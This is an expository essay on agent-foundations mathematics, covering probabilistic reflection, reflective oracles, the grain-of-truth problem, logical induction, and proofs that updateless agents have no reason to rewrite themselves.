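In 2013, Stuart Armstrong observed that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason probabilistically. He found this by reworking the proof of Löb's theorem, replacing "A is provable" with "the agent's probability for A is at least 0.9", or some other high number. One line of the original proof states that if L has a proof, T can prove that L has a proof. The exact counterpart would be that an agent whose probability for L is at least 0.9 is certain that its probability is at least 0.9. Armstrong required only that the agent be certain that its probability exceeds 0.899, or 0.8999, or any other number below 0.9.

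That small loss stops the proof. Let L be the sentence "if my probability for L is at least 0.9, then A". The agent can show that A is true if its probability for L is at least 0.901, or any other number above 0.9. To finish the proof, it would have to show the same for 0.9 itself, which it can't do.

Armstrong also gave a counterexample to Löb's theorem for probabilities, since the theorem might have had another proof. Let F be a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. Suppose the agent can prove that its probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to 1, and that its probability for "not F" is above 0.9. It can then prove that its probability for F is below 0.1. This means it can prove "if my probability for F is at least 0.9, then F", because it can prove that the condition is false. If Löb's theorem held for probabilities, the agent could then prove F.

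An agent of this kind can know that it doesn't believe a contradiction, whereas T can't prove its own consistency. But the counterexample works only because the agent has already ruled out F. To trust a successor, the agent needs a reason to rely on its own future confidence in a statement it hasn't settled, and the counterexample doesn't show that it has one.

### A probability function that describes itself

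Armstrong was examining a design by Paul Christiano. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls the design a "loophole" in the logician Alfred Tarski's theorem that no expressive language can contain its own definition of truth. Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed that a language can still contain a symbol for its own probabilities.

Their function P gives a number from 0 to 1 to every sentence in the language, including sentences about P. It must be coherent, which means that it behaves like a spread of probability over all the ways the sentences could consistently be true or false together. Theorems therefore get probability 1 and contradictions get 0. P must also satisfy a reflection principle. For every sentence φ and all fractions a and b,

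a < P(φ) < b ⇒ P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1

where 'φ' is the code number of φ. In words, if the agent's probability for φ lies strictly between a and b, the agent is certain that it does.

Let G be the sentence "you assign me a probability below 30%", addressed to the agent.

1. Suppose P(G) is below 0.3, say 0.29. The agent is then certain that its probability for G lies between 0.28 and 0.295. It is therefore certain that G is true, so P(G) is 1, not 0.29.
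2. Suppose P(G) is above 0.3, say 0.4. The agent is then certain that its probability for G lies between 0.35 and 0.45. It is therefore certain that G is false, so P(G) is 0, not 0.4.
3. P(G) is therefore exactly 0.3.

This is consistent because the agent doesn't know its exact probability for G. It is certain that this probability lies between 0.29 and 0.31, and between 0.2999 and 0.3001, but every open interval around 0.3 contains values both below and above 0.3, so the agent can't tell from these bounds whether G is true. It assigns a probability of 0.3 to the value being below 0.3 and 0.7 to the value being 0.3 or more. If it knew that the value was exactly 0.3, it would know that G was false and would have to lower its probability for G to 0.

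Christiano and his co-authors used Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to prove that such a P exists. For any coherent function Q, consider the set of coherent functions that give probability 1 to every correct statement of the form "Q('φ') lies between a and b". The theorem guarantees that some function belongs to its own set, so it gives probability 1 to every correct statement of this form about itself.

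The proof doesn't show how to find P, and no program could compute it. If one could, we could take the sentences in order and add each one or its negation to a list, choosing an option that has positive probability together with the list so far. The list would be a consistent set of axioms that includes arithmetic and proves or disproves every sentence, but by Gödel's incompleteness theorem no program can produce such a set.

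### What the agent can't believe about itself

The reflection principle is a fact about P that we can state from outside. If the agent were also certain of the general principle and of its own coherence, it could follow the three steps about G and conclude that its probability for G is exactly 0.3. It would then infer that G is false and assign it probability 0, which contradicts the value of 0.3.

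*Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves the stronger result that the agent can't give any positive probability to the combination of its own coherence and the general principle. This ended a plan to start with a small probability and raise it by conditioning repeatedly, since conditioning can't raise a probability of 0. A weaker general principle might still work.

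*Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* describes another problem. Let H be the sentence "my probability for H is less than 1". If the agent's probability for H were less than 1, the agent would be certain of this and therefore certain of H, which is a contradiction. So its probability for H is 1. The agent is then certain that this probability is above 0.9, above 0.99, and so on, and under the standard rules of probability it is certain of all these statements together. But it is also certain of H, so it believes that its probability for H falls short of 1 by an amount greater than zero and smaller than every ordinary fraction.

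No ordinary number fits this description, so the agent is certain that arithmetic has extra, nonstandard numbers, like those that the theories in Herreshoff's sequence require. The agent can avoid this false belief and keep a version of the reflection principle if the rules of probability are relaxed so that certainty about each statement in an infinite list doesn't carry over to the whole list. *How to express self-referential probability* instead gives up precise probabilities for some sentences, which receive only a range in its Kripkean semantics, and uses a truth predicate to state principles about self-knowledge.

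### Reflective oracles

Programs that try to predict one another run into the same kind of paradox. In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second if they differ. Suppose both players are programs, and each has the other's source code. If each runs the other to see what it will do, neither ever finishes. If both could predict correctly, there would be no consistent outcome, because whichever player was going to lose would switch.

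Game theory deals with this by letting players choose at random, but it treats the players as special objects outside the rest of the world. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, removed this special treatment. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that any program can consult. A query consists of a program M, which may itself consult the oracle, and a fraction p. The oracle's answers O(M, p) obey two rules:

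P(M returns 1) > p ⇒ O(M, p) = 1

P(M returns 1) < p ⇒ O(M, p) = 0

If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with whatever odds it needs.

A program can ask the oracle whether the program itself is more likely to return 1 than 0, and then return the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answered 1 more than half the time, the program would return 1 less than half the time, so the oracle should always answer 0. If the oracle answered 1 less than half the time, it should always answer 1. The oracle is therefore consistent only if it answers 1 with probability one half. The program then returns 1 exactly half the time, and in that case the oracle may answer at random.

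To prove that an oracle can do this for every query at once, Fallenstein and colleagues consider two infinite tables, one listing the probability that the oracle answers 1 to each query and the other listing the probability that each program returns 1. The programs' probabilities determine which answers are correct, and the oracle's answers in turn affect what the programs return. A reflective oracle corresponds to a pair of tables that are consistent with each other, and Kakutani's theorem again guarantees that such a pair exists.

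The program that contradicts the oracle shows why the random answers are necessary. Let q be the probability that the oracle answers 1. The correct answer is 1 if q is below 0.5 and 0 if q is above 0.5, so its graph jumps from 1 to 0 without crossing the line where the answer equals q. Allowing any answer when q is exactly 0.5 fills the jump with a vertical segment, which crosses the line at 0.5.

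An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions, 0 and 1. Let u(0) and u(1) be their expected utilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent asks whether a program E is more likely to return 1 than 0, where

P(E returns 1) = (u(1) − u(0) + 1) / 2

The agent then takes the action whose number matches the oracle's answer. If action 0 is worth 0.20 and action 1 is worth 0.15, E returns 1 with probability 0.475, so the oracle answers 0 and the agent takes the better action. If the actions are equally good, either answer is acceptable. Because the agent makes a single query and stops, E can safely simulate a world that contains other agents of the same kind.

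Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents that choose this way always play a Nash equilibrium, where no agent would gain by being the only one to change strategy. In Matching Pennies, each agent chooses heads half the time, and the randomness comes from the oracle. In a game with several equilibria, each equilibrium corresponds to some reflective oracle, so which one the agents play depends on the oracle.

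These agents still choose by causal decision theory (CDT), since E computes what would happen if only the agent's own action changed. Two identical agents therefore both defect in the prisoner's dilemma, because mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Although they model each other perfectly, they still have the usual reasons CDT agents have to rewrite themselves.

Reflective oracles also allow the procrastination paradox. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* shows that an oracle can predict for every agent in an endless series that a later one will press the button, even though none ever does. These predictions are consistent because each depends only on a later one. Christiano's logic fails in a similar way. Fallenstein suggested excluding the case by considering only utility functions on which very late actions make very little difference.

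### A prior that includes one's equals

A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each of a set of hypotheses, and revises these probabilities as it learns. It is guaranteed to learn to predict other agents only if its prior gives some probability to how they actually behave. Game theorists call this condition a grain of truth.

The condition is hard to meet when the other agents are Bayesian too. Suppose two players play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and each believes that the other will cooperate until some round t, or until somebody defects, and then always defect. The best response to this belief is always a policy of the same type, so each player's prior includes the policy the other actually follows. But if the players also consider tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response may be a policy that neither considered.

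In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein found a much larger set of hypotheses that includes the best responses to itself. The set contains every environment that a program with access to a given reflective oracle can simulate. An agent makes predictions by averaging those of the hypotheses, weighted by each hypothesis's probability. A program with the same oracle can calculate this average and choose the best action based on it, so the set also contains environments inhabited by agents that reason this way.

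AIXI is Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. It considers every environment that an ordinary program can simulate, gives simpler ones more weight, and follows the plan with the highest expected reward. No ordinary program can compute what AIXI does, so AIXI never considers a world that contains another AIXI. A reflective version, which uses an oracle, can consider worlds that contain agents as powerful as itself, so it could represent an equally powerful successor. In a chain of proof-based agents, by contrast, each successor has weaker axioms. But the reflective agent also considers successors that behave badly, and the theorem gives it no reason to expect one that behaves well.

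A grain of truth doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. Leike and colleagues describe two Bayesian agents that play Matching Pennies without knowing the game. One repeats heads, heads, tails and wins two thirds of the rounds, while the other always plays heads and wins one third. The second agent could win every round by playing the opposite sequence. But each agent's prior makes the agent nearly certain that departing from its routine would permanently end its rewards, so neither experiments.

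Agents that use Thompson sampling avoid this trap. Such an agent picks a hypothesis at random, according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. Leike and colleagues prove that if all the agents do this, then for any fixed margin, the probability that an agent's policy is within that margin of the best response approaches 1. The agents don't necessarily learn what would have happened if they had acted differently. This would be a serious gap for an agent considering a rewrite, since it might have to try the rewrite to learn that it is harmful.

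Leike and colleagues describe a program that computes better and better approximations to a reflective oracle. At stage k, it proposes answers to the first k queries, runs the programs those queries are about for k steps, and backtracks if an answer conflicts with the programs' behavior. Each answer converges, but nobody can tell when it is close to its final value.

Cole Wyeth and colleagues extended these results in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025). They spelled out definitions and algorithms that the earlier paper had left implicit. The announcement *New paper on reflective oracles and grain of truth problem* mentions that they also allowed queries about programs with more than two possible outputs. They point out that the theory requires all the agents to use the same reflective oracle, and that this assumption is hard to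 justify. Many such oracles exist, they can give different answers at the thresholds, and separate agents have no obvious reason to settle on the same one.

### Agents that learn to predict themselves

Planning far ahead requires an agent to work out what it will do at every later step. Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI from 2023, instead learns to predict its own behaviour from experience. It picks the action a with the highest value of

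Q(h, a) = E[r + γ · V(h′, ζ)]

Here h is the history so far, r is the next reward, h′ is the history after that reward, and γ is the discount factor. V(h′, ζ) is the value of the future if the agent behaves from then on as its self-model ζ predicts. The realistic agent of Everitt and colleagues uses nearly the same formula, but it knows its future policy, while Self-AIXI has to estimate its own.

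According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), Self-AIXI's behaviour approaches AIXI's in the long run. This requires Self-AIXI's model of itself to give some probability to its real policy (a "grain of truth"), since otherwise the model might never become accurate. Wyeth and colleagues met this condition with reflective oracles, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* meets it with both reflective oracles and a new construction, the reflective universal inductor. The paper also notes that Self-AIXI keeps its model of itself separate from its model of the world, so it doesn't represent itself as part of its environment.

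Wyeth has also studied an agent that predicts its actions and observations as a single sequence and treats its next action as evidence about the rest of the sequence. This is a form of evidential decision theory (EDT). The agent chooses as well as one that plans its whole future optimally, but only if it trusts its later self to choose well.

The assumption matters even in a simple case. Suppose an agent can take $3 now or plant a crop that will be worth $10 if it remembers to harvest it. If it expects to harvest with probability q, planting is worth 10q dollars, so it takes the $3 whenever q is below 0.3. It then never plants and never learns that it would have harvested the crop, so an agent that trusts itself too little may never get the evidence that would raise its trust.

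*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) gives a reason to trust such an agent's predictions, rather than its choices. Its predictor is a weighted average of all the hypotheses that use the oracle, and a hypothesis whose shortest description is k bits long has weight 2⁻ᵏ. The predictor is itself one of these hypotheses, and so is any version of it that a program produces by adjusting its probabilities. Because each hypothesis has positive weight, none can outperform the predictor by more than a fixed total. This total is k bits when performance is measured by the logarithm of the probability given to what happened.

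Suppose the predictor keeps assigning 70% to events that happen 90% of the time. A corrected version that assigns them 90% would gain about 0.17 bits per prediction on average. If the corrected version takes 20 bits to describe, its lead would reach the limit after about 120 predictions, so the error can't last much longer than that.

Reflective AIXI still has unlimited computing power. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends it as an excellent and perhaps underappreciated model of an agent within its environment, but calls the unlimited computing power its main limitation, because it leaves unclear how the agent would treat recursive self-improvement. A real agent might want a successor that thinks faster or for longer, but an agent that can already consult the oracle about anything has much less to gain from such a successor.

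### Logical induction

Real agents are uncertain about many facts that follow from what they already know, such as a distant digit of π. Ordinary probability theory doesn't cover this uncertainty, because it requires an agent to be certain of everything that follows from its beliefs. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues developed an alternative in *Logical Induction* (2016), which treats an agent's probabilities as prices in a market.

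Every mathematical sentence φ has a share that pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. The price on day n, written Pₙ(φ), is the agent's probability for φ on that day. A theorem prover runs alongside the market and publishes more proven sentences each day.

A trader is a program that reads the prices and decides what to buy and sell. Its orders must vary continuously with the prices, so a tiny change in a price can't turn a large purchase into a large sale. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay below some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. A gain or loss is possible if it would result from some assignment of true and false to the sentences that is consistent with what the theorem prover has published so far.

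The logical induction criterion requires that no efficiently computable trader exploit the market. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it takes on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Suppose a share of φ and a share of "not φ" together sell for 90 cents day after day. Exactly one of the two shares will pay $1, so a trader who buys both each day makes a riskless 10 cents a day. This can't continue in a market that meets the criterion, so the two prices must add up to $1 in the long run.

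*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account, states the main theorem, which is that for any order the theorem prover works in, some computable market satisfies the criterion.

1. List all the efficient traders. On each day, include a few more of them, each with a limited budget so that it can't lose more than a set amount.
2. Add up their orders as though they came from a single "supertrader".
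3. Find prices at which the supertrader has nothing to gain. If it wants to buy at the current price, the price is too low, and if it wants to sell, the price is too high. Because its orders vary continuously, there are always prices at which it either places no orders or places only pointless ones, such as paying $1 for a share that can never be worth more.
4. Publish prices very close to these, and repeat the next day.

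If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the supertrader would eventually profit from that trader's gains, because the budgets limit what the other traders can lose. But the prices keep the supertrader from making more than a small fixed sum, so no efficient trader can exploit the market.

The market can also price sentences about its own future prices. Suppose φₙ is a sentence that the market considers on day n, and m is a later day, such as 2ⁿ. The self-trust theorem states that

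Eₙ[1(φₙ) · Ind(Pₘ(φₙ) > p)] ≳ p · Eₙ[Ind(Pₘ(φₙ) > p)]

Eₙ is the market's expectation on day n, and 1(φₙ) is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 otherwise. Ind is 0 if the later price is p or less, rises steadily to 1 as the price goes from p to slightly above it, and stays at 1 for higher prices. The sign ≳ means the left side is at least as large as the right, apart from a shortfall that disappears as n grows.

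In words, conditional on its later probability for φₙ being above p, the market's current probability for φₙ is at least about p. For example, if on day n it assigns a 40% chance to its later probability being clearly above 0.9, it assigns a probability of at least about 0.36 to this happening and φₙ being true. The market can do this without working out the later probability or the reasoning behind it in advance, so the theorem satisfies the Vingean principle.

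Ind has to rise gradually because of sentences like G. Suppose φₙ means "the price of this sentence on day m will be below 0.3", and let p be 0.3. If the later price is even slightly above 0.3, the sentence is false. With a sharp cutoff, the market would have to give at least 30% in that case to a sentence known to be false. Ind gives almost no weight to a price barely above 0.3, and in the long run the market's price for such a sentence will be very close to 0.3. Self-trust holds within a small margin, as it does with Christiano's function, but here a program can compute the probabilities.

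These guarantees concern only the long run. A market could set every price at 50 cents for its first billion days and still satisfy the criterion, because traders could make only a limited amount of money in that time. The theorem doesn't give a date after which an agent may safely rely on the market's prices. The algorithm is also far too slow to use. It finds each day's prices by trying combinations, and just 20 sentences priced to the nearest cent have more than 10⁴⁰ possible combinations.

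In the self-trust theorem, the later reasoner is the same market running the same algorithm with more time. An agent that rewrites itself may build a successor that reasons differently or has different goals, and the theorem doesn't apply to that successor.

Logical induction also has no decision rule, so anyone who builds an agent on it, including an updateless agent, has to add a rule. The obvious rule, to take the action with the highest expected utility conditional on taking it, can fail in the five-and-ten problem. If the agent becomes nearly certain that it won't take the $10 bill, its probability of getting $10, conditional on taking the bill, is a ratio of two prices that are both close to zero. Traders can make very little money by correcting either price, so the ratio may be badly wrong and the agent may keep taking the $5.

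## Proving that an updateless agent leaves itself unchanged (2018 to 2026)

An agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) seems to have no reason to rewrite itself, since it already does what it would have wanted to commit to. Demski and his co-authors published a proof of this in *Understanding Trust* in March 2025 and knew of no earlier published proof.

### Delegating to a future self

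Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, explain the problem with two characters. Alexei plays a video game from outside it, can hold the whole game in his head, and never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world and made of the same sort of parts, so she can alter herself and build tools and other agents.

Whichever of these she does, she faces a problem that Demski and Garrabrant call robust delegation. An initial agent wants a more capable successor to pursue the initial agent's goals. The initial agent decides what the successor will be like, but it has to judge something smarter than itself. The successor has to serve an agent whose goals may look confused. Demski and Garrabrant compare the successor's task to helping a toddler, who can seem to want almost anything if you frame the questions the right way.

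"Embedded Agency" treats building a successor as a problem that an agent can't avoid. The future self of Emmy, its example agent, is part of her environment, so keeping her own goals steady is much the same problem as passing them to a new agent. A standard Bayesian agent starts with every hypothesis it will ever need and only rules hypotheses out, which keeps its earlier choices from working against its later ones. Emmy is too small to start with all those hypotheses, so her earlier and later selves can come into conflict.

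Updatelessness removes some of these conflicts. In one of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, Alice gets a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that it is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If her card is low, showing it costs her nothing and hiding it costs 25 cents. But if she always shows a low card, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose $1 whenever she has one. Her average loss is then 50 cents, against 25 cents if she never shows her card. Before the deal, Alice would therefore want to commit to hiding a low card, which a UDT agent does without a commitment.

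However, UDT makes the earlier self choose a response to everything the later self might observe. The earlier self is usually less capable, and it can't choose responses to possibilities it hasn't thought of. This is hard to reconcile with the Vingean principle, which the proof-based results had satisfied only for limited decision rules such as satisficing.

### Edits and effective behaviour

Demski and colleagues describe an agent by its policy-points, which are pairs (o, a) of an observation o and an action a available after it. A policy is a set of policy-points with one action for each observation. The agent's memory counts as part of what it observes.

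Some actions, called edits here, modify the agent itself. An edit m forces the agent to give particular responses to particular observations. For every edit m there is an action m̂ that looks the same from outside but leaves the agent unchanged. If m is a robot rewiring itself with a soldering iron, m̂ is the robot convincingly pretending to do so.

We can remove an edit from a policy by putting the pretence in its place and writing in the responses that the edit would have forced. If π is the policy and m is its response to o, the new policy responds to each observation o′ with

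- m̂, if o′ is o
- the forced response, if m forces a response to o′
- π(o′) otherwise

An edit may force another edit, so we may have to repeat this. The policy that remains when no edits are left is the effective policy, eff(π), which produces the same outward behaviour as π. Demski and colleagues assume there is always exactly one such policy. This rules out endless loops of edits and pairs of edits that would force different responses to the same observation depending on which edit came first.

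A small example, which is not from *Understanding Trust*, shows how this works. A heating controller makes one choice in the morning and one in the evening. In the morning it can charge a battery or wait, and in the evening it can set the heat to low or high. Its prior gives these expected utilities:

| | Evening: low | Evening: high |
|---|---|---|
| Morning: charge | 6 | 10 |
| Morning: wait | 4 | 7 |

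Suppose the controller can also charge the battery and rewrite itself to choose high in the evening. If its policy is to make this edit in the morning and choose low in the evening, its effective policy is to charge while pretending to rewrite itself, then choose high.

### Two short theorems

The first theorem concerns UDT 1.1, the version that chooses a whole policy at once. It requires a fairness assumption because an environment could otherwise punish agents for staying as they are. Policy fairness means any two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. A predictor in Newcomb's problem may read the agent's code without violating this, as long as she responds only to what the code would make the agent do.

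Theorem 1 states that under policy fairness, UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a policy that contains edits.

1. Take any policy π that contains edits. Its effective policy eff(π) contains none.
2. Since eff(π) has no edits left to remove, it is its own effective policy.
3. So π and eff(π) have the same effective policy, and by policy fairness they have the same expected utility.
4. Every policy with edits is therefore matched by an equally good policy without them.

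The agent may still edit itself when there is a tie, but its outward behaviour will then match that of an optimal policy without edits.

The theorem is nearly trivial. UDT 1.1 can already choose any pattern of behaviour, and policy fairness means that edits matter only through behaviour, so an edit cannot improve the agent's results. Even an edit that made the agent think faster would be worth nothing in this model unless it changed a response. Demski and colleagues are also dissatisfied because a single calculation settles every response, so the agent never has to trust another decision. They doubt that anyone could build a powerful agent this way, since a real agent has to think afresh in new situations.

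UDT 1.0 chooses each response separately and may be uncertain about the others, which fits the Vingean principle better. But it can have a good reason to edit itself. The two-button game pays $10 for choosing green twice and $5 for choosing red twice. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 20% chance that it will choose green in the other round. Green is then worth $2 and red $4. If the agent could also press green and fix its second choice as green, that option would be worth $10, so the agent would choose it.

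Demski and colleagues rule out such cases with an assumption called policy coordination. If a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual policy, then each of that policy's responses, judged separately, must look at least as good as the agent's actual response. The two-button game violates this assumption because choosing green twice is better than choosing red twice, but each green choice looks worse than red when judged separately.

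Theorem 2 states that under policy fairness and policy coordination, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers an edit.

1. Suppose the agent strictly prefers an edit after observing o. Its actual policy π\* then responds to o with an edit.
2. By policy fairness, eff(π\*) is as good as π\*.
3. By policy coordination, the response of eff(π\*) to o must look at least as good as the edit.
4. That response isn't an edit, so the agent doesn't strictly prefer an edit after all.

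The agent here trusts itself because policy coordination guarantees that its separate decisions never trap it in a bad policy. Demski and colleagues call policy coordination "a bold and unjustifiable assumption" and wanted a proof in which the agent's trust comes from knowing how it makes decisions.

### An agent that reasons about its own rule

Theorem 3 proves the same result for UDT 1.0 from five different assumptions. Let m be an edit available after o, and let b be the response that m forces to another observation o′. V(x, y) is the agent's expected utility under its prior, given that it responds to o with x and to o′ with y. V(x) is its expected utility given only that it responds to o with x. The assumptions are as follows.

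- Limited self-modification: every edit forces the response to exactly one other observation, and the forced response is not itself an edit.
- Fine-grained fairness: the edit m is worth the same as the pretence m̂ would be if the agent were going to respond to o′ with b anyway.
- Faith in joint argmax: the agent may not know which pair of responses is best. It must nevertheless expect at least as much from giving "the o′ part of the best pair", under that description, as the best pair is worth.
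- Action coordination: the agent is certain that the best response to o′, judged separately, is also the o′ part of the best pair.
- Knowledge of the decision procedure: the agent is certain that it will respond to o′ with whatever UDT 1.0 selects, though it may not know what that is.

Let J stand for "the o′ part of the best pair" and R for "whatever UDT 1.0 selects after o′". In each line below, x ranges over the responses to o that are not edits. The last column gives the values for a foolish edit the heating controller might consider, waiting in the morning and forcing itself to choose low in the evening.

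| Step | Reason | Heating example |
|---|---|---|
| V(m) = V(m̂, b) | Fine-grained fairness | 4 |
| ≤ maxₓ V(x, b) | m̂ is one of the options for x | 6 |
| ≤ max over x and y of V(x, y) | b is one of the options for y | 10 |
| ≤ maxₓ V(x, J) | Faith in joint argmax | 10 |
| = maxₓ V(x, R) | Action coordination | 10 |
| = maxₓ V(x) | Knowledge of the decision procedure | 10 |

The edit is therefore worth no more than the best action that isn't an edit. A sensible edit, such as charging and forcing the evening choice to be high, is worth 10, but so is charging and leaving that choice to the evening self. There is only one forced response to deal with because self-modification is limited.

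The proof never requires the agent to look up its response to o′, so Demski and colleagues consider the result Vingean. Under an earlier version of the theorem, given in an appendix, an edit is no better than the corresponding pretence. That version needs a stronger form of coordination, under which learning one response never changes which response to the other observation is best. The heating example would violate this condition if waiting left the battery so empty that low heat became the better evening choice.

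### What the agent has to know about its later choice

Demski and colleagues compare faith in joint argmax to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They think it almost violates the Vingean principle. The agent has to estimate what its later response will achieve as well as if it knew that response, although it doesn't have to know it.

Suppose the heating controller lacks this knowledge and thinks there is a 20% chance that it will choose low in the evening. Charging is then worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2, while charging and forcing itself to choose high is still worth 10. The controller would give up as much as 0.8 to make the edit, even if it was going to choose high anyway.

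The assumption is stricter than the chess comparison suggests. Under the ordinary rules of probability, the value of charging is an average over the evening responses that the controller thinks it might give. An average can equal the maximum only if everything that contributes to it equals the maximum. So if one evening response is better than all the others, the controller must predict with certainty that it will choose that one. Otherwise, every response it might give must look equally good, supposing that the controller gives it. A chess player who trusts her own judgement is in a similar position, since she may think that any move she ends up choosing will probably be strong.

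But a chess player of this kind doesn't fit fine-grained fairness. Learning that she will choose a move is evidence that the move is good, but forcing herself to play it is not. Treating the two alike makes edits look better than they are. This doesn't break the proof, which would still work if the edit were worth less than the pretence combined with the forced response.

The theorem also covers only very simple edits. An edit can't depend on the agent's current policy, and it must be certain to work. Demski and colleagues think they could considerably relax the restriction to one policy-point, but they expect some limit to remain for agents that learn. An agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change to infinitely many of its responses was a good idea, because at any finite time it will have seen only some of the consequences.

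Another difficulty is that the agent needs beliefs about its own expected utilities to reason about what UDT 1.0 will select. These expectations inside expectations lead to paradoxes. Christiano's self-describing probability function would avoid them, but no program can compute it.

### Why early beliefs make a poor guide

Demski and colleagues see computational uncertainty as the next obstacle. They use the term for uncertainty about unfinished calculations, which logical induction deals with. An agent without this uncertainty could calculate what its rule will select, so trusting its later self would be no different from predicting it. Theorem 3 is interesting only for an agent that can't make that calculation.

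A logical inductor is such an agent, but UDT would have to use its earliest prices as the prior, and those can be almost anything. Suppose an agent initially gives a sound bridge design a 10% chance of holding, only because it hasn't done the calculations. If it still used that number after doing them, it would refuse to build the bridge.

Omega could base the counterfactual mugging on a digit of π instead of a coin, and ask for $10 if the digit is odd. An agent that judges by its latest calculations would refuse to pay once it had calculated the digit, although it would have wanted to commit to paying before then. An agent that pays is logically updateless, meaning that it judges its choices as if it had not done some of its calculations.

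*Universal Inductors*, which followed soon after the paper on logical induction, tried to build a logically updateless version of UDT. *A Failed Attempt at Updatelessness Using Universal Inductors* explains why this didn't work. A universal inductor gives more weight to sequences with shorter descriptions. The digits of a constant like π have a very short description, and a sequence that matches them for a long time before departing from them needs a longer one. The inductor therefore predicts the real digits with confidence, even without the axioms of arithmetic, and gives very little weight to a world in which a digit came out differently.

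*An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* separates this obstacle from the problem of reasoning sensibly about actions the agent doesn't take. It assumes the second problem is solved and the agent has a trusted system for working out what would have followed from a different strategy. The agent could then use that system as a rough substitute for updatelessness.

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* proposes a more direct method. The agent runs a logical inductor for a short time and uses it to choose a policy, which specifies how to use the results of a longer run. This handles several of the standard problems. But the short run must be long enough to produce sensible beliefs and short enough not to reveal the digit that Omega will use, and such a length may not exist. The post expresses doubt that the method will yield the insights one would want from a real solution.

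### The mugging with a biased coin

Demski and colleagues vary the counterfactual mugging to show how an updateless agent can use evidence. Omega's coin is now biased, and every bias is equally likely. Omega lets the agent watch some practice tosses before the toss that counts. The stakes are still $10 on heads and $100 on tails.

In one version, Omega considers what the agent would have done on heads after seeing the same practice tosses. If the chance of heads given those tosses is h, a policy of paying after them has an expected value of

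100(1 − h) − 10h = 100 − 110h

The agent should therefore pay if h is below 10/11 and refuse if h is above it. If every bias is equally likely at the start and n practice tosses all land heads, h equals (n + 1)/(n + 2). The agent is therefore indifferent after nine heads and should refuse after ten.

In the other version, Omega averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, and pays the $100 with a probability equal to the agent's overall probability of paying. The final toss has a 50% chance of landing tails when judged from the start. If a particular series of practice tosses has probability P, paying after that series adds

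P × (0.5 × 100 − 10h) = P × (50 − 10h)

to the agent's expected winnings. This is positive for every possible h, so the agent should pay even after ten heads in a row.

The same agent with the same prior ignores the evidence in one version and follows it in the other, depending on whether Omega takes the evidence into account when working out what the agent would have done. More generally, a UDT agent acts as though it had updated on an observation if its response has almost no effect on what happens after other observations, or on how likely each observation is. Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat its own calculations the same way. It would then use what it had worked out about the bridge, because nobody is rewarding or punishing it for what it would have done if the calculation had turned out differently. A bad prior would then do less harm.

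### Treating a change of mind as an observation

Applying this to calculations requires saying what counts as a computational observation. Thinking longer changes an agent's beliefs even if nothing new happens in the world. Demski and colleagues therefore replace the observation with the agent's whole list of beliefs, so that a policy specifies an action for every list the agent might have.

To weigh the different belief states the agent might reach, UDT needs prices for sentences that describe those states. But on any given day, a logical inductor has prices for only finitely many sentences. A sentence stating all of those prices is far longer than any sentence the inductor has priced, so the inductor has no meaningful price for it.

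Sam Eisenstat's unpublished solution, Bayesian logical induction, fills in the missing prices. It leaves the prices of the short sentences almost unchanged, apart from rounding them so that only finitely many price lists are possible each day. It then sets the prices of the long sentences so that learning tomorrow's price list counts as ordinary evidence. If Q is a possible list for tomorrow and Q[φ] is the price it gives to φ, today's probabilities must satisfy

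P(φ | tomorrow's list is Q) = Q[φ]

P(φ) = Σ P(tomorrow's list is Q) · Q[φ]

with the sum running over all the possible lists. Suppose φ costs 60 cents today and will cost either 90 or 40 cents tomorrow. The agent must then assign a probability of 0.4 to the first list and 0.6 to the second, since 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.6. Thinking for another day now looks like an ordinary Bayesian update, in which the agent observes its own new prices.

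The two conditions still permit foolish beliefs. For example, an agent could satisfy both while being certain that tomorrow's prices will be the same as today's. If a price then changed, the agent would have to update on something it had considered impossible. Demski and colleagues conclude that Eisenstat's proposal needs further conditions linking the prices of long sentences to those of short ones.

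Demski and colleagues suggest two conditions. The first is that the expected value of A + B should equal the expected value of A plus that of B. The second, which came from Martín Soto, is that an agent that believes a general statement should also believe its instances, however long they are. The agent could then apply what it knows about the effects of its behaviour to sentences too long for it to have considered. Demski and colleagues conjecture that some version of these conditions will make a tiling theorem possible. In 2023, Soto and Demski had already found conditions that were enough to define a version of UDT for such an agent, but the version wasn't very good and didn't lead to a theorem.

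### Should an agent ignore what it has worked out?

Soto came to doubt that updatelessness would solve most of the problems people hoped it would. An agent that commits early does so before it has thought about much, so its commitment may be a bad one. If it instead waits and decides later which information to ignore, that decision will depend on the information, and the benefit of ignoring it will be lost. Soto was particularly worried about bargaining. Each side may gain by committing before it works out what the other will do, so both may rush into incompatible commitments.

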